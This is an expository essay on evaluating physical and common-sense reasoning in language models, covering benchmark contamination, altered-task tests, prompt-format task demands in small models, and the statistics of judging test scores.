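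Memory probably did matter for the much older Winograd schemas, more than half of which are in RedPajama. Rewording a sample of 100 schemas lowered the largest Llama 1 model's accuracy by 23 points, from 91% to 68%. Rewording 100 questions from WinoGrande's private test set lowered it by only 10 points. The samples are small, but memory would produce a difference in this direction.

As Pythia models increased from 1 to 12 billion parameters, their score on the original questions rose from 54% to 63%, while their score on the reworded ones stayed at 52% or 53%. The larger models would have seemed to have more common sense to anyone who tested them only with the original wording.

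### How much of a drop memory explains

New questions are often harder than old ones, so a tester needs to know how much of a drop to expect from difficulty alone. Suppose a model gets 90% of a set of well-known questions right and 70% of a matched set of new ones. People who have seen neither set get 92% and 88%. Let $M$ stand for the model's scores and $H$ for people's:

$$(M_{\text{known}} - M_{\text{new}}) - (H_{\text{known}} - H_{\text{new}}) = (90 - 70) - (92 - 88) = 16$$

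People scored 4 points lower on the new questions, which gives an estimate of how much harder those questions are. The model scored 20 points lower, and greater difficulty doesn't explain the other 16. The most likely explanation is that the model had memorized answers to the original questions, though unfamiliar wording could also contribute.

The model probably remembered far more than 16% of the known questions, because remembering an answer makes no difference if the model would have been right anyway. Without memory, it should score about 74% on the known questions, 4 points more than on the new ones. If it remembers a share $m$ of the answers and gets 74% of the rest right, then

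$$m + 0.74\,(1 - m) = 0.90, \quad \text{so} \quad m = \frac{0.16}{0.26} \approx 0.62$$

A gap of 16 points could thus mean that the model remembered about three-fifths of the known questions. However, if each of the four scores comes from 100 independent answers, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 14 points either way. With 1,000 answers each, it is about 4 points. The calculation also assumes that questions that are harder for people are harder for the model by the same amount. That is doubtful for a BabyLM, which may get a question wrong because of a word that no adult would notice.

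A gap of zero between a model's scores on known and new questions doesn't rule out memory either, because a model that has learned the type of question scores higher on both. For example, after Olmo 3's extra training on half of MuSR, comparing its scores on the two halves would have shown almost no gap, although the training had raised both by about 20 points.

### Altered tasks and old riddles

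Much of the recent work on altered tasks goes back to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which took 11 tasks that language models did fairly well and changed a condition in each. For instance, the models had to add in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13 (one nine and three ones), judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or locate objects on a map with the compass directions changed. The way to solve each task stayed the same, so a system with a general method should have done about as well as before.

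GPT-4 and three other models did much worse on the altered tasks, in some cases falling from nearly perfect to nearly zero on addition. A model might fail because it overlooked the new condition, so each task came with a simpler check, such as which number follows another in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, so familiarity helped. But most scores on the altered tasks were still above chance, and models that did better on the usual version tended to do better on the altered one too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They didn't test people, and some of the altered tasks may have been harder in themselves.

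*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and made 50 versions of each. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions, as would be expected if the models had seen some of the originals before. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, though GPT-4o's scores hardly dropped.

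The researchers also added irrelevant details to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, and the model seems to have learned that pattern. Remembering one particular problem wouldn't cause this mistake.

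Newer models have similar trouble with riddles. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles and took the trick out of each. In one riddle, a horse on a 5-meter rope reaches food 15 meters away because the other end of the rope is loose. In the altered version, the rope is tied to a post and the food is 3 meters away, so the horse can walk to it.

Without extended reasoning, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right, excluding answers from people who already knew a riddle. The altered questions were therefore easier for people who didn't already know the riddles. Adding the models' drop of 34.2 points to the people's gain of 30.0, as in the calculation above, gives a gap of 64.2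 points.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested directly whether models had memorized the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Remembering a riddle made a model more likely to solve it but less likely to solve its altered version. This test can be used on any model that generates text, even one whose training text is secret.

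However, not all of the 64 points come from memory of particular riddles. In about nine out of ten of their mistakes on the altered questions, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. They could have done this just because they had learned that questions of this type usually contain a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this mistake.

Logic puzzles show the same pattern. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered 25 famous puzzles in 149 ways, and eleven models that had been almost perfect on the originals did worse than people on the new versions. But a system that fails an altered puzzle may still be able to solve the same problem in different words. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes famous puzzles changed so that the answer is trivial. All the models did better when the same trivial problems were told as different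 stories, so the familiar wording had been hurting their performance. A tester who changes the nine eggs under a laptop to one egg could likewise add a question about a tray on a single orange.

### Worlds with other rules

Even an unfamiliar story takes place in a world the system has read about. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) invented worlds with different physical laws. In one, a push sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so $F = mv$ replaces $F = ma$. A block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it, and a dropped stone falls at a constant speed. The models read 12 plain descriptions of such events and had to work out the rules without using words like "velocity" or "friction". They then made predictions from the rules they had inferred.

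Predictions about amounts best show which physics a model used. In our world, a stone that falls for twice as long falls four times as far, because $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. In the invented world it falls only twice as far, because $s = vt$. The answer "farther" is right in both worlds, so only the ratio can distinguish them.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts, and 6 of the 15 passed every stage. Gemini reverted to real physics when stating the rules in four of its five attempts. GPT-5.5 got the rules and predictions right all five times but failed three times because its list of rules was repetitive or poorly organized, so the pass rate understates how well it did. All 15 attempts failed in another world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change there but often calculated the amount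 using real physics.

Zhang's exercises require much more than common sense, and an early system would make no progress on them. The test about rain that shrinks trophies needs only one new fact and one question, plus a check that the system took in the fact. Even then, a wrong answer is hard to interpret, because a system that answers that the wet trophy still won't fit has ignored the rule but is right about real rain.

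Rare combinations of ordinary things avoid this difficulty because the real laws of physics still apply. In *TAILOR*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested image and video generators on 80 tasks, each with one usual tool, two unusual tools that would work and two that couldn't. For example, a coin can tighten a screw, but a sponge can't cut a carrot. Human judges used a checklist to score whether the tool had the right effect. Nano-Banana-2, the best image generator in the study, scored 78% with usual tools, 55% with unusual tools that would work and 51% with tools that couldn't.

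Much of that drop may reflect trouble with drawing. When the prompt stated the outcome, so the generator had nothing to predict, the scores were 76%, 60% and 55%. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) makes this comparison using three kinds of prompts: those that follow a real law, those that change the law and state the result, and those that change the law and leave the model to predict the result.

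Unusual tools make a better test in words than in pictures. "Can a coin tighten a screw?" and "Can a sponge cut a carrot?" have opposite answers, but both pairings are unusual, so a system that rejects every odd tool will get the coin wrong. The tester still has to check that each pairing is rare in text. Using a coin as a screwdriver is a well-known household tip, so the system may have read the answer.

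### Searching the training text

The makers of an early system often have all of its training text, so they can start by searching that text for pieces of the question's exact wording. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, looking for runs of 13 words, and for GPT-4, looking for 50 matching characters. Searching for the test's name also helps, since papers and news articles about a test often quote its questions.

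Rewordings need another method. Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

For each test question, researchers took the most similar training passages and had a language model judge whether any was a duplicate, meaning that someone who learned to solve the passage could also solve the question. They found a duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test, in about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data. No standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. At least 49.5% of a logic test called ZebraLogic had also been copied word for word into data from a late stage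 of training, an error Olmo's makers have since corrected.

Preparing that much text for the search took two days on eight powerful processors. The 100 million words used to train a BabyLM take up little more than half a gigabyte, so preparing them would take minutes. A person could then read the 20 closest passages for each of 50 questions without help from a language model.

Searching for key phrases shows whether the text contains the fact. For the question about Lena, who lines a colander with a plastic bag, the makers can look for "colander" near "plastic bag". If they found a story in which someone does this and the water stays in, it would count as a duplicate by Spiesberger and colleagues' standard because it contains the answer. A sentence saying that plastic bags hold water would not count, since the system would still have to apply that fact to the colander.

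Even a single copy of a question is worth finding. Wei and colleagues showed that models memorize a text better when it makes up a larger share of the training data, and one question is a far larger share of a BabyLM's text than of the 100 billion tokens in their smaller collection. However, small models tend to memorize less. Models can also forget a text that appears only early in training, so a snapshot from the middle of training may remember a question that the finished model has forgotten.

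Finding no copy of a question in the training data is weaker evidence than finding one, because a search can miss copies. The language model used to judge Olmo 3's data missed 30% of one kind of duplicate in a check against human labels, and nobody examined the passages that ranked too low. A system that started from another company's model, or learned from text that a larger model wrote, may also have picked up answers that its makers' own files don't contain. A search also can't show that a system has learned a type of question, because there is no particular phrase to look for.

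If the model is small, its makers can also delete the suspicious passages, train it again and check whether it still gives the right answers. Two training runs can differ by chance, so a change in one or two answers means little. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) suggests adding some test questions to the training data on purpose, measuring how much they raise the score and using the result to correct other scores. Its simulations use Hubble's models because the twin that never saw the added questions shows the true score.

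## Whether a wrong answer from a small system shows a missing ability

Memorized questions make a score too high. Small systems also get scores that are too low, because a system can have the knowledge a question tests and still answer wrong. People have argued about how often this happens since 2020, when OpenAI gave some outsiders access to GPT-3. GPT-3 was very large for its time, with 175 billion parameters, but like many early systems today, it had learned only to continue text and had not been specially trained to answer questions.

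### A teaspoon of grape juice

Lacker (2020), in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, gave GPT-3 a few sample questions with answers, such as who won the World Series in 1995, and then added his own. GPT-3 correctly answered that an elephant is heavier than a mouse, but it also answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Lacker asked what would be left in a box holding a marble and a paper clip if he put in a pencil and took out the marble. GPT-3 answered that a paper clip was left, omitting the pencil. It also answered that a blade of grass has one eye.

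In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) had GPT-3 continue short stories. In one story, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell anything because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but nothing about the world.

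Gwern Branwen, a writer who had experimented with GPT-3 at length, replied to such lists of failures that sampling from a model can show that knowledge is present but not that it is absent, because another prompt might have worked. Lacker himself warned that GPT-3's behavior could change drastically with the prompt, and linked to an example in which Branwen got it to track objects through several steps.

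Marcus and Davis had expected this reply and tried rewording the question themselves. They told GPT-3 that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, repeated the juice story and offered two answers. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to ask GPT-3 for advice about what is safe to drink, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge.

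The right answer doesn't show that GPT-3 had the knowledge either. Marcus and Davis printed the new wording only with grape juice, and GPT-3 might have given the same answer for bleach. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* does list the original wording with four different liquids. They used temperature 0, at which GPT-3 always continues with the most probable word, and 0.7, at which it picks words partly at random, so the same story can continue differently each time.

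| Added to the cranberry juice | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | You are in the hospital | It tastes OK |
| Suntan lotion | You are in the hospital | It tastes kind of funny |
| Lubricant | You are in a hospital bed | The first sip is OK |
| Grape juice | You are dead | It tastes a little funny |

Marcus and Davis counted the first three answers at temperature 0 as successes and the fourth as a failure. Compared as minimal pairs, all four look like the same default, because GPT-3 predicted disaster whatever went into the glass. Neither its answer about bleach nor its answer about grape juice is therefore good evidence of what it knew. The story encourages this default, since a narrator who mentions that you can't smell your drink is usually leading up to something bad.

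### 157 tests of one model

The full list has 157 tests, of which Marcus and Davis counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They call these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had first tried their stories on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out every story it continued sensibly. GPT-3 itself then continued many of the remaining stories sensibly, so a failure on one version of a model, at one setting, was a poor predictor of failure on another.

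Changing only a model's sampling settings could change whether its answer was judged right or wrong. At temperature 0, GPT-3 proposed sawing through the door to move a table that was too wide for the doorway. At temperature 0.7, it proposed taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis accepted as a success.

Some of the failures also had little to do with physics. In one story, a sack of potatoes lies on top of the flour you need for baking. In GPT-3's continuation, you have to move the potatoes, which is right, but then someone has stolen the butter. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because the butter is irrelevant. In another story, you try to scoop soup out of a bowl with a plate. GPT-3's continuation correctly described the plate as too wide, but then the waiter brought a butter knife instead of a spoon, and this was also marked as a failure. It is fair to mark such stories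 down for incoherence, but a tester who wants to know whether the system can identify which object is on top of another has to score that step separately.

### Teaching GPT-3 to object

Lacker's question about the blade of grass has a different problem, because nothing in his prompt suggested that GPT-3 could reject a question. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a prompt that fixed this by introducing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, with examples of each. GPT-3 then rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including one about how many eyes a foot has. It missed the question about the volume of a square.

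GPT-3 also rejected some sensible questions. It answered "yo be real" when asked how a computer hard drive works, apparently because both of the sample questions that began with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "how" questions to the samples fixed this. But GPT-3 still rejected the question of why Hawaii has so many rainbows, and one of the nonsense samples had mentioned rainbows and Hawaii.

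GPT-3's failure to object to nonsense was at least partly a matter of prompting, but the same prompt that invited it to object did little for questions about what is physically possible. GPT-3 still answered that a person can ride a mouse, that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox and that you can walk to Mars. Sample questions about sizes and distances might have fixed these errors, but nobody reports trying them.

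Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He added "I don't know" as a third possible answer and asked questions that were meaningful but odd. When asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, GPT-3 answered "yo be real", the reply meant for nonsense. When asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license, it answered "I don't know". Five of its seven actual answers were right. Davis judged that GPT-3 distinguished the three kinds of question better than chance, but not reliably.

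This argument is out of date for large models. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes giving a later version of GPT-3 questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2. For each one, he also asked a similar new question to check whether OpenAI had just added Marcus's examples by hand, and he concluded that it hadn't. The argument is still current for small models, which fail many of the questions that large ones now pass.

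### The demand gap

Psychologists have had the same argument about children. Babies of six to nine months look toward an object when somebody names it, long before they can say the word. A classic test checks whether children know that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change their number. Many more four- to six-year-olds answer correctly when a "naughty teddy" disturbs the row by accident than when an adult rearranges it on purpose. Presumably, when an adult moves the counters and then asks about them, children take this as a hint that something has changed, which adds a task demand unrelated to number.

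Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether a harder question format hurts weak models more than strong ones. A small model that lacks an ability should do badly in every format, but one that has the ability and struggles with the format should gain more from an easier format than a large model does. They compared an easier and a harder format on four tasks, none of them about the physical world, using 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

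| Task | Harder format | Easier format | Does the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | Write the digits | Compare the probabilities of given answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| A chair and a coat cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more. What does the coat cost? | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of $1.50 (right) and $3 (tempting) | Not clearly |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Read off the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
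| Tell "that chair" from "that chairs" | Ask which sentence is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

The p-values give the probability of a trend at least this strong if size made no difference to the gap. For three of the tasks, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds. If $p_{\text{easy}}$ and $p_{\text{hard}}$ are a model's accuracies in the two formats, the gap is

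$$G = \log\frac{p_{\text{easy}}}{1-p_{\text{easy}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{hard}}}{1-p_{\text{hard}}}$$

For example, a small model that scores 60% in the easier format and 20% in the harder one has a gap of 1.79 in log-odds. A large model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.81. A tester who used only the harder format would think the models were 60 points apart, but the easier format puts them 30 points apart.

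The gap also depends on training. Hu and Frank tested OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the digit patterns and the word prediction at ten points in its training. In both tasks, progress appeared sooner in the easier format. When they measured the probability of the right last word directly, it rose quickly and leveled off, but it was still climbing when they asked for the word in a question. When in training an ability "appears" therefore depends partly on the test format.

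The comparison between writing and choosing has a weakness, because a model can choose the right answer by luck. A model with no ability gets about 50% right when choosing between two options. If it writes the right answer 1% of the time, its gap is 4.6, much larger than in either example above, though it has no hidden knowledge. The coat question shows how this can happen. The small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they gave much higher probabilities to strange answers that were neither. The large models strongly preferred the tempting answer, but it would be odd to conclude that the small models were better at rejecting it.

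The grammar task avoids this problem, since guessing gives 50% in both formats. Of the four tasks, it is also the most similar to the tests of physical common sense that compare two sentences. Kauf and colleagues found a similar gap for everyday events when they tested Mistral in several formats. They didn't test whether that gap shrinks as models grow, so the claim that task demands hide physical common sense especially in small models is still an inference from other subjects.

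Removing a task demand is different from making a question easier. In Hu and Frank's arithmetic example, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while a word problem adds the demand of reading. A tester who shortens a row of gears from twelve to three makes the mechanical problem easier. If she keeps twelve gears but stops asking for the answer as a letter from A to D, she removes a demand and leaves the mechanical problem unchanged.

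### Impossible or merely unlikely

Probability scoring has few task demands, so a failure there should be better evidence that an ability is missing. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* reports what looks like such a failure, since no model beat chance when word association favored the impossible sentence. Michaelov and colleagues also made seven other comparisons with the same set of English sentences, in which the words were less misleading. The models they followed through training generally improved on those, so the models weren't incompetent at this kind of task overall. They also found that the models gave common words higher probabilities than rare ones whether or not the event was possible.

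In a physical example from earlier work, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves are an odd choice but would work, and water wouldn't. Over a set of such stories, GPT-3 on average gave the odd but workable option a higher probability than the unworkable one. Two smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, did not do so consistently.

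Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked inside the models instead. As a model reads a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. The researchers took the list at the final period for pairs of sentences such as baking a cake in an oven and in a freezer. Let $r_i^{+}$ be the list for the more possible sentence of pair $i$, and $r_i^{-}$ the list for the other. They averaged the differences over $n$ pairs:

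$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

This gives a direction from "less possible" to "more possible". To judge a new pair with lists $r_a$ and $r_b$, they checked whether $r_a \cdot \bar{v}$ or $r_b \cdot \bar{v}$ was larger. They calculated a separate direction for each pair of categories, such as probable and impossible.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat the probabilities on sentences from three other collections. One was the source of Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences, and the advantage remained on the pairs with misleading words. The directions also reflected how people judge events. The table compares predictions for the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 with the share of people who called an event possible.

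| Someone is about to... | From internal directions | From the sentence's probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Both columns of predictions come from a formula that the researchers fitted to people's answers about other events. The formula used three numbers for the internal directions and only one for the probability, which gave the directions an advantage. But three numbers from random directions did worse, so the extra numbers can't explain the whole difference.

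The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Michaelov and colleagues showed that a tester can't tell from a sentence's probability whether the model represents the event as impossible. Their result also matters for what models write, because a model generates words according to their probabilities. Lepori and colleagues showed that information about possibility can be found along certain directions in a model's internal states. That doesn't mean the model uses this information to answer questions, though they have some preliminary evidence that pushing a model along these directions changes what it writes.

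Neither result shows that a very small model has an ability its wrong answers hide. Below 2 billion parameters, the directions worked much worse, and plain probabilities were better at telling probable events from nonsensical ones. The distinction between improbable and impossible events also emerged last, both as models grew and as OLMo trained. A BabyLM usually has far fewer than 2 billion parameters, so looking inside one for this distinction may well find nothing. That wouldn't prove the distinction is absent, because the method looks for a single direction and a model could store the information in a more complicated way.

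### Eleven versions of one question

*BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) is a test designed for models that learn from child-sized amounts of text. It has 19 tasks taken from research on children, in multiple-choice form, and scores them by probability so that a model doesn't have to write anything. Dhole compared two versions of GPT-2, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million. On physical cause and effect, which includes the idea that a cause comes before its effect, the first scored 63.64% and the second 100%.

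Each task has only 11 questions, so these scores mean 7 right and 11 right. The questions also aren't independent, because GPT-5.2 wrote one question for each task and then ten variants meant to change the surface details but keep the logic. Dhole used variants to keep the result from depending on one wording, and they help with that, but they give little evidence of whether a model would get a different question about causes right.

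Suppose first that the questions were independent. If each has two options, a model that guesses gets at least 7 of 11 right 27% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for 7 of 11 runs from about 31% to 89%, so the first model's true accuracy could be well below chance or far above it. The improvement from 7 to 11 isn't strong evidence either. The two models made four mistakes in 22 answers, all by the first model. If the mistakes were distributed at random, the first model would make all four 4.5% of the time. Across 19 tasks, we would expect about one such result by chance.

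Variants of the same question make things worse, because a model that likes the right option in one of them will probably like it in the others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's answers to two variants, 11 questions are worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{11}{1 + 10\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. With a correlation of 1, the model has really answered one question, and its perfect score is one right answer counted eleven times.

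Other scores on the test suggest that answers within a task did tend to be right or wrong together. A model guessing independently between two options on each question would get a task all right or all wrong about once in a thousand times. This happened in 3 of the 38 results. The model trained on less text got every question about analogical problem solving wrong and every question about the number of counters right. With ten times as much training text, accuracy on learning causal structures fell from 9 of 11 to 2 of 11. The extra text may have changed which kind of answer the model prefers, and all the variants may have the same kind of right answer. This seems more likely than extra text destroying an ability so thoroughly.

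Dhole's two models got 109 and 112 of the test's 209 questions right. A better test of physical cause and effect would have eleven unrelated events, such as a tipped glass, a cut string and a blown-out candle, each with a second version in which the right answer is reversed.

For models of this size, a chance-level score on EWoK is much better evidence of a missing ability than a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The French model's score has a margin of error of about 2 points instead of 30, and EWoK's scoring doesn't require a model to understand instructions or follow an answer format. However, the model may have scored at chance because it didn't know the words.

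### Words the system hardly knows

The vocabulary filter in *Baby Scale* removes only the clearest cases of unknown words, because it checks word pieces rather than whole words. A rare word like "toothpick" could pass because "tooth" and "pick" are both common. The filter also leaves different questions for models with different training texts, so their scores are comparable only on the questions it kept for all of them.

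A tester can sort the questions by how often their rarest word occurs in the model's training data. If the model is at chance on questions with rare words and well above it on questions with common ones, vocabulary explains much of the failure. If it is at chance on both, she has to look for another reason. She can also rewrite a question in the kind of language the model was trained on. If that was parents talking to toddlers, the training data may never mention a sledge but probably mentions a toy car on a string, so she can use the car in the question.

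Large models have the same trouble in languages they handle poorly, such as Ekpeye. A tester can check whether the language or the physics caused a wrong answer by asking the question in English and Ekpeye, then having the model translate the Ekpeye version. If the model answers correctly in English but can't translate the Ekpeye, its wrong answer in Ekpeye points to weak Ekpeye rather than a gap in physical common sense. This comparison isn't possible with a model trained on only one language, so simple wording matters more.

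### Before calling an ability absent

Suppose a BabyLM answers that Ann can push her sledge away with a rope. Before concluding that the model hasn't learned what ropes can do, a tester can go through these checks, starting with the easiest.

1. She gives the question to some people. Critics of GPT-3 mocked it for answering nonsense such as the world record for walking across the English Channel. A comment on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* points out that someone has in fact walked across, through the tunnel, in 11 hours.
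2. She counts how often "rope", "push" and "sledge" occur in the training text, and replaces any rare word.
3. She uses the same format for something the model must have read many times, such as whether snow is cold. If it fails that too, the format is probably the problem.
4. She asks prerequisite questions, such as whether a rope bends.
5. She compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the rope and for the pole. If "yes" becomes more probable with the pole, the model has picked up something, even if it answers "yes" both times.
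6. She repeats the comparison with unrelated cases, such as a wet towel and a broom handle, or a chain and an iron bar.
7. If the model is large enough, she looks for the distinction in its internal representations.

A model that fails all of these may still know about ropes in some way nobody has thought to test. But Branwen's point doesn't require a tester to keep searching forever. After a fair search, she can claim that this model, at this stage of training, doesn't distinguish ropes from poles in any of the formats she tried, which is specific enough for someone else to disprove.

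### Easing a test until anything passes

Each of these changes gives the model another chance to score well by guessing. On ten yes-or-no questions, a guesser gets at least eight right about 5% of the time. If the model guesses afresh each time, a tester who tries 20 wordings and reports the best score will report at least eight right about two times in three. She can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the wording and another to measure the score.

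A prompt can also do part of the work. A comment on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* makes this argument about "yo be real". Normally almost no questions are nonsense, perhaps 1 in 10,000. Once the prompt announces nonsense questions, the figure might be 1 in 3. To become 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense, a system needs evidence that multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{0.8/0.2}{(1/3)/(2/3)} = 8 \quad \text{with the announcement, and} \quad \frac{0.8/0.2}{0.0001/0.9999} \approx 40{,}000 \quad \text{without it}$$

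The commenter made up these starting figures for illustration, but the difference is real. Two words that rarely occur together, such as "Obama" and "prime number", might be enough to multiply the odds by 8. Multiplying them by 40,000 takes something closer to understanding the question. GPT-3's success with the announcement is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same success without it would have been.

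A tester who makes a question easier for a small system has to make both versions easier by the same amount and still score the difference between them. If she tells a BabyLM that some things are too floppy to push with, she has to say so before the question about the pole as well. She can also give the easier test to a system that certainly lacks the ability, such as a program that only counts which words occur together. If that program also passes, she has made the test too easy.

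## How much a test result supports

Suppose a tester writes 20 new minimal pairs about pushing and pulling with limp and stiff objects, and a BabyLM gets both halves right in 11 of them, or 55%. To judge what this score shows about the model, the tester has to work out how often a system without the ability being tested would do at least as well.

### Eleven pairs out of twenty

Luck is the easiest explanation to check. A system that tosses a coin for every answer gets both halves of a pair right a quarter of the time, so on average it gets 5 pairs of 20. Its chance of getting 11 or more is

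$$P(X \ge 11) = \sum_{k=11}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.25^{k}\, 0.75^{20-k} \approx 0.004$$

That is about 0.4%, or one guesser in 250. Favoring one answer doesn't help, because a system that answers "yes" with probability $q$, whatever the question, gets both halves right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most a quarter.

The 0.4% is not the probability that the BabyLM was guessing. To judge that, the tester also needs to know how probable the result is for a system with some ability. For a system that truly handles 60% of such pairs, the comparison is

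$$\frac{0.6^{11} \times 0.4^{9}}{0.25^{11} \times 0.75^{9}} \approx 53$$

The result is 53 times as probable for that system as for a guesser, so the tester should multiply her prior odds of ability over guessing by 53. If only 1 in 50 similar models has turned out to have the ability, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 53 to 49, or roughly even. Starting odds that low aren't unreasonable for BabyLMs, since the ones described earlier scored at or near chance on EWoK.

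The figure of 60% also matters. A system that handles 90% of pairs would hardly ever score as low as 11 out of 20, and against that system the same result favors guessing by 57 to 1. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate is about 32% to 77%. This result supports saying that the model often gets these right, but not that it knows what ropes can do.

These figures assume that the 20 pairs are independent. Rewordings of the same situation count for less, as they did in BabyReasoningBench. If the tester had written four situations and reworded each one five times, with a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same situation, her 20 pairs would count as fewer than seven independent ones. A guesser gets at least 4 of 7 pairs right about 7% of the time.

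The nine pairs that the model failed are worth a look too, because different kinds of system fail differently.

| System | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each answer | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always gives the same answer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Changes its answer in every pair, in a random direction | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Handles 60% of pairs and gives a default answer in the rest | 60% | 40% | 0% |

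The system in the third row changes its answer when a word changes, but in a random direction. It would get 11 or more pairs right 41% of the time, so the BabyLM's score alone can't rule out this explanation. The explanation becomes very unlikely if all nine failures are pairs with one right answer, but a good one if most of them have the two answers swapped.

### Why a shortcut needs its own comparison

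Odds of 53 to 1 against guessing are no evidence against a shortcut. Suppose the model has only learned that "push" goes with words like "pole" and "stick", and that this association gives the right answers in 60% of the pairs. The result is then equally probable whether the model has the ability or only the shortcut, so the odds between them are 1 to 1. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart. With 110 right out of 200, the odds against guessing would exceed $10^{17}$ to 1, but the odds between ability and shortcut would still be 1 to 1.

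The tester needs pairs on which the two explanations predict different scores. In one such pair, Ann's rope froze stiff overnight in one version and only got wet in the other. Both versions contain "rope" and "push", so a model that relies on the association between tools and verbs has to guess, and should get about 25% of such pairs. A model with the ability should still get about 60%. If the BabyLM gets 11 of 20 again, the result favors ability over this shortcut by 53 to 1, whereas a score of 5 favors the shortcut by 156 to 1. A score of 8 would be almost no evidence either way, because it is nearly as probable under one explanation as under the other.

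Even a second score of 11 would be evidence against only this shortcut. The word "stiff" might itself often appear with "push" in the training text, and checking that would take another set of pairs.

### Right once and right every time

Systems that write their answers usually pick words partly at random, so they can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Google DeepMind built a test with this in mind in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout.

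Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored the same answers in several ways. The table gives the results for the best five.

| What counts as success | Top five models |
|---|---|
| One attempt at one prompt is right | 96% to 98% |
| The model succeeds at least once in four attempts, scored by family | 100% |
| Every attempt at every prompt in the family is right | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

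OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the strictest measure, at 92.4%. It fell short on the equivalent of about ten families of questions that it could answer at least some of the time.

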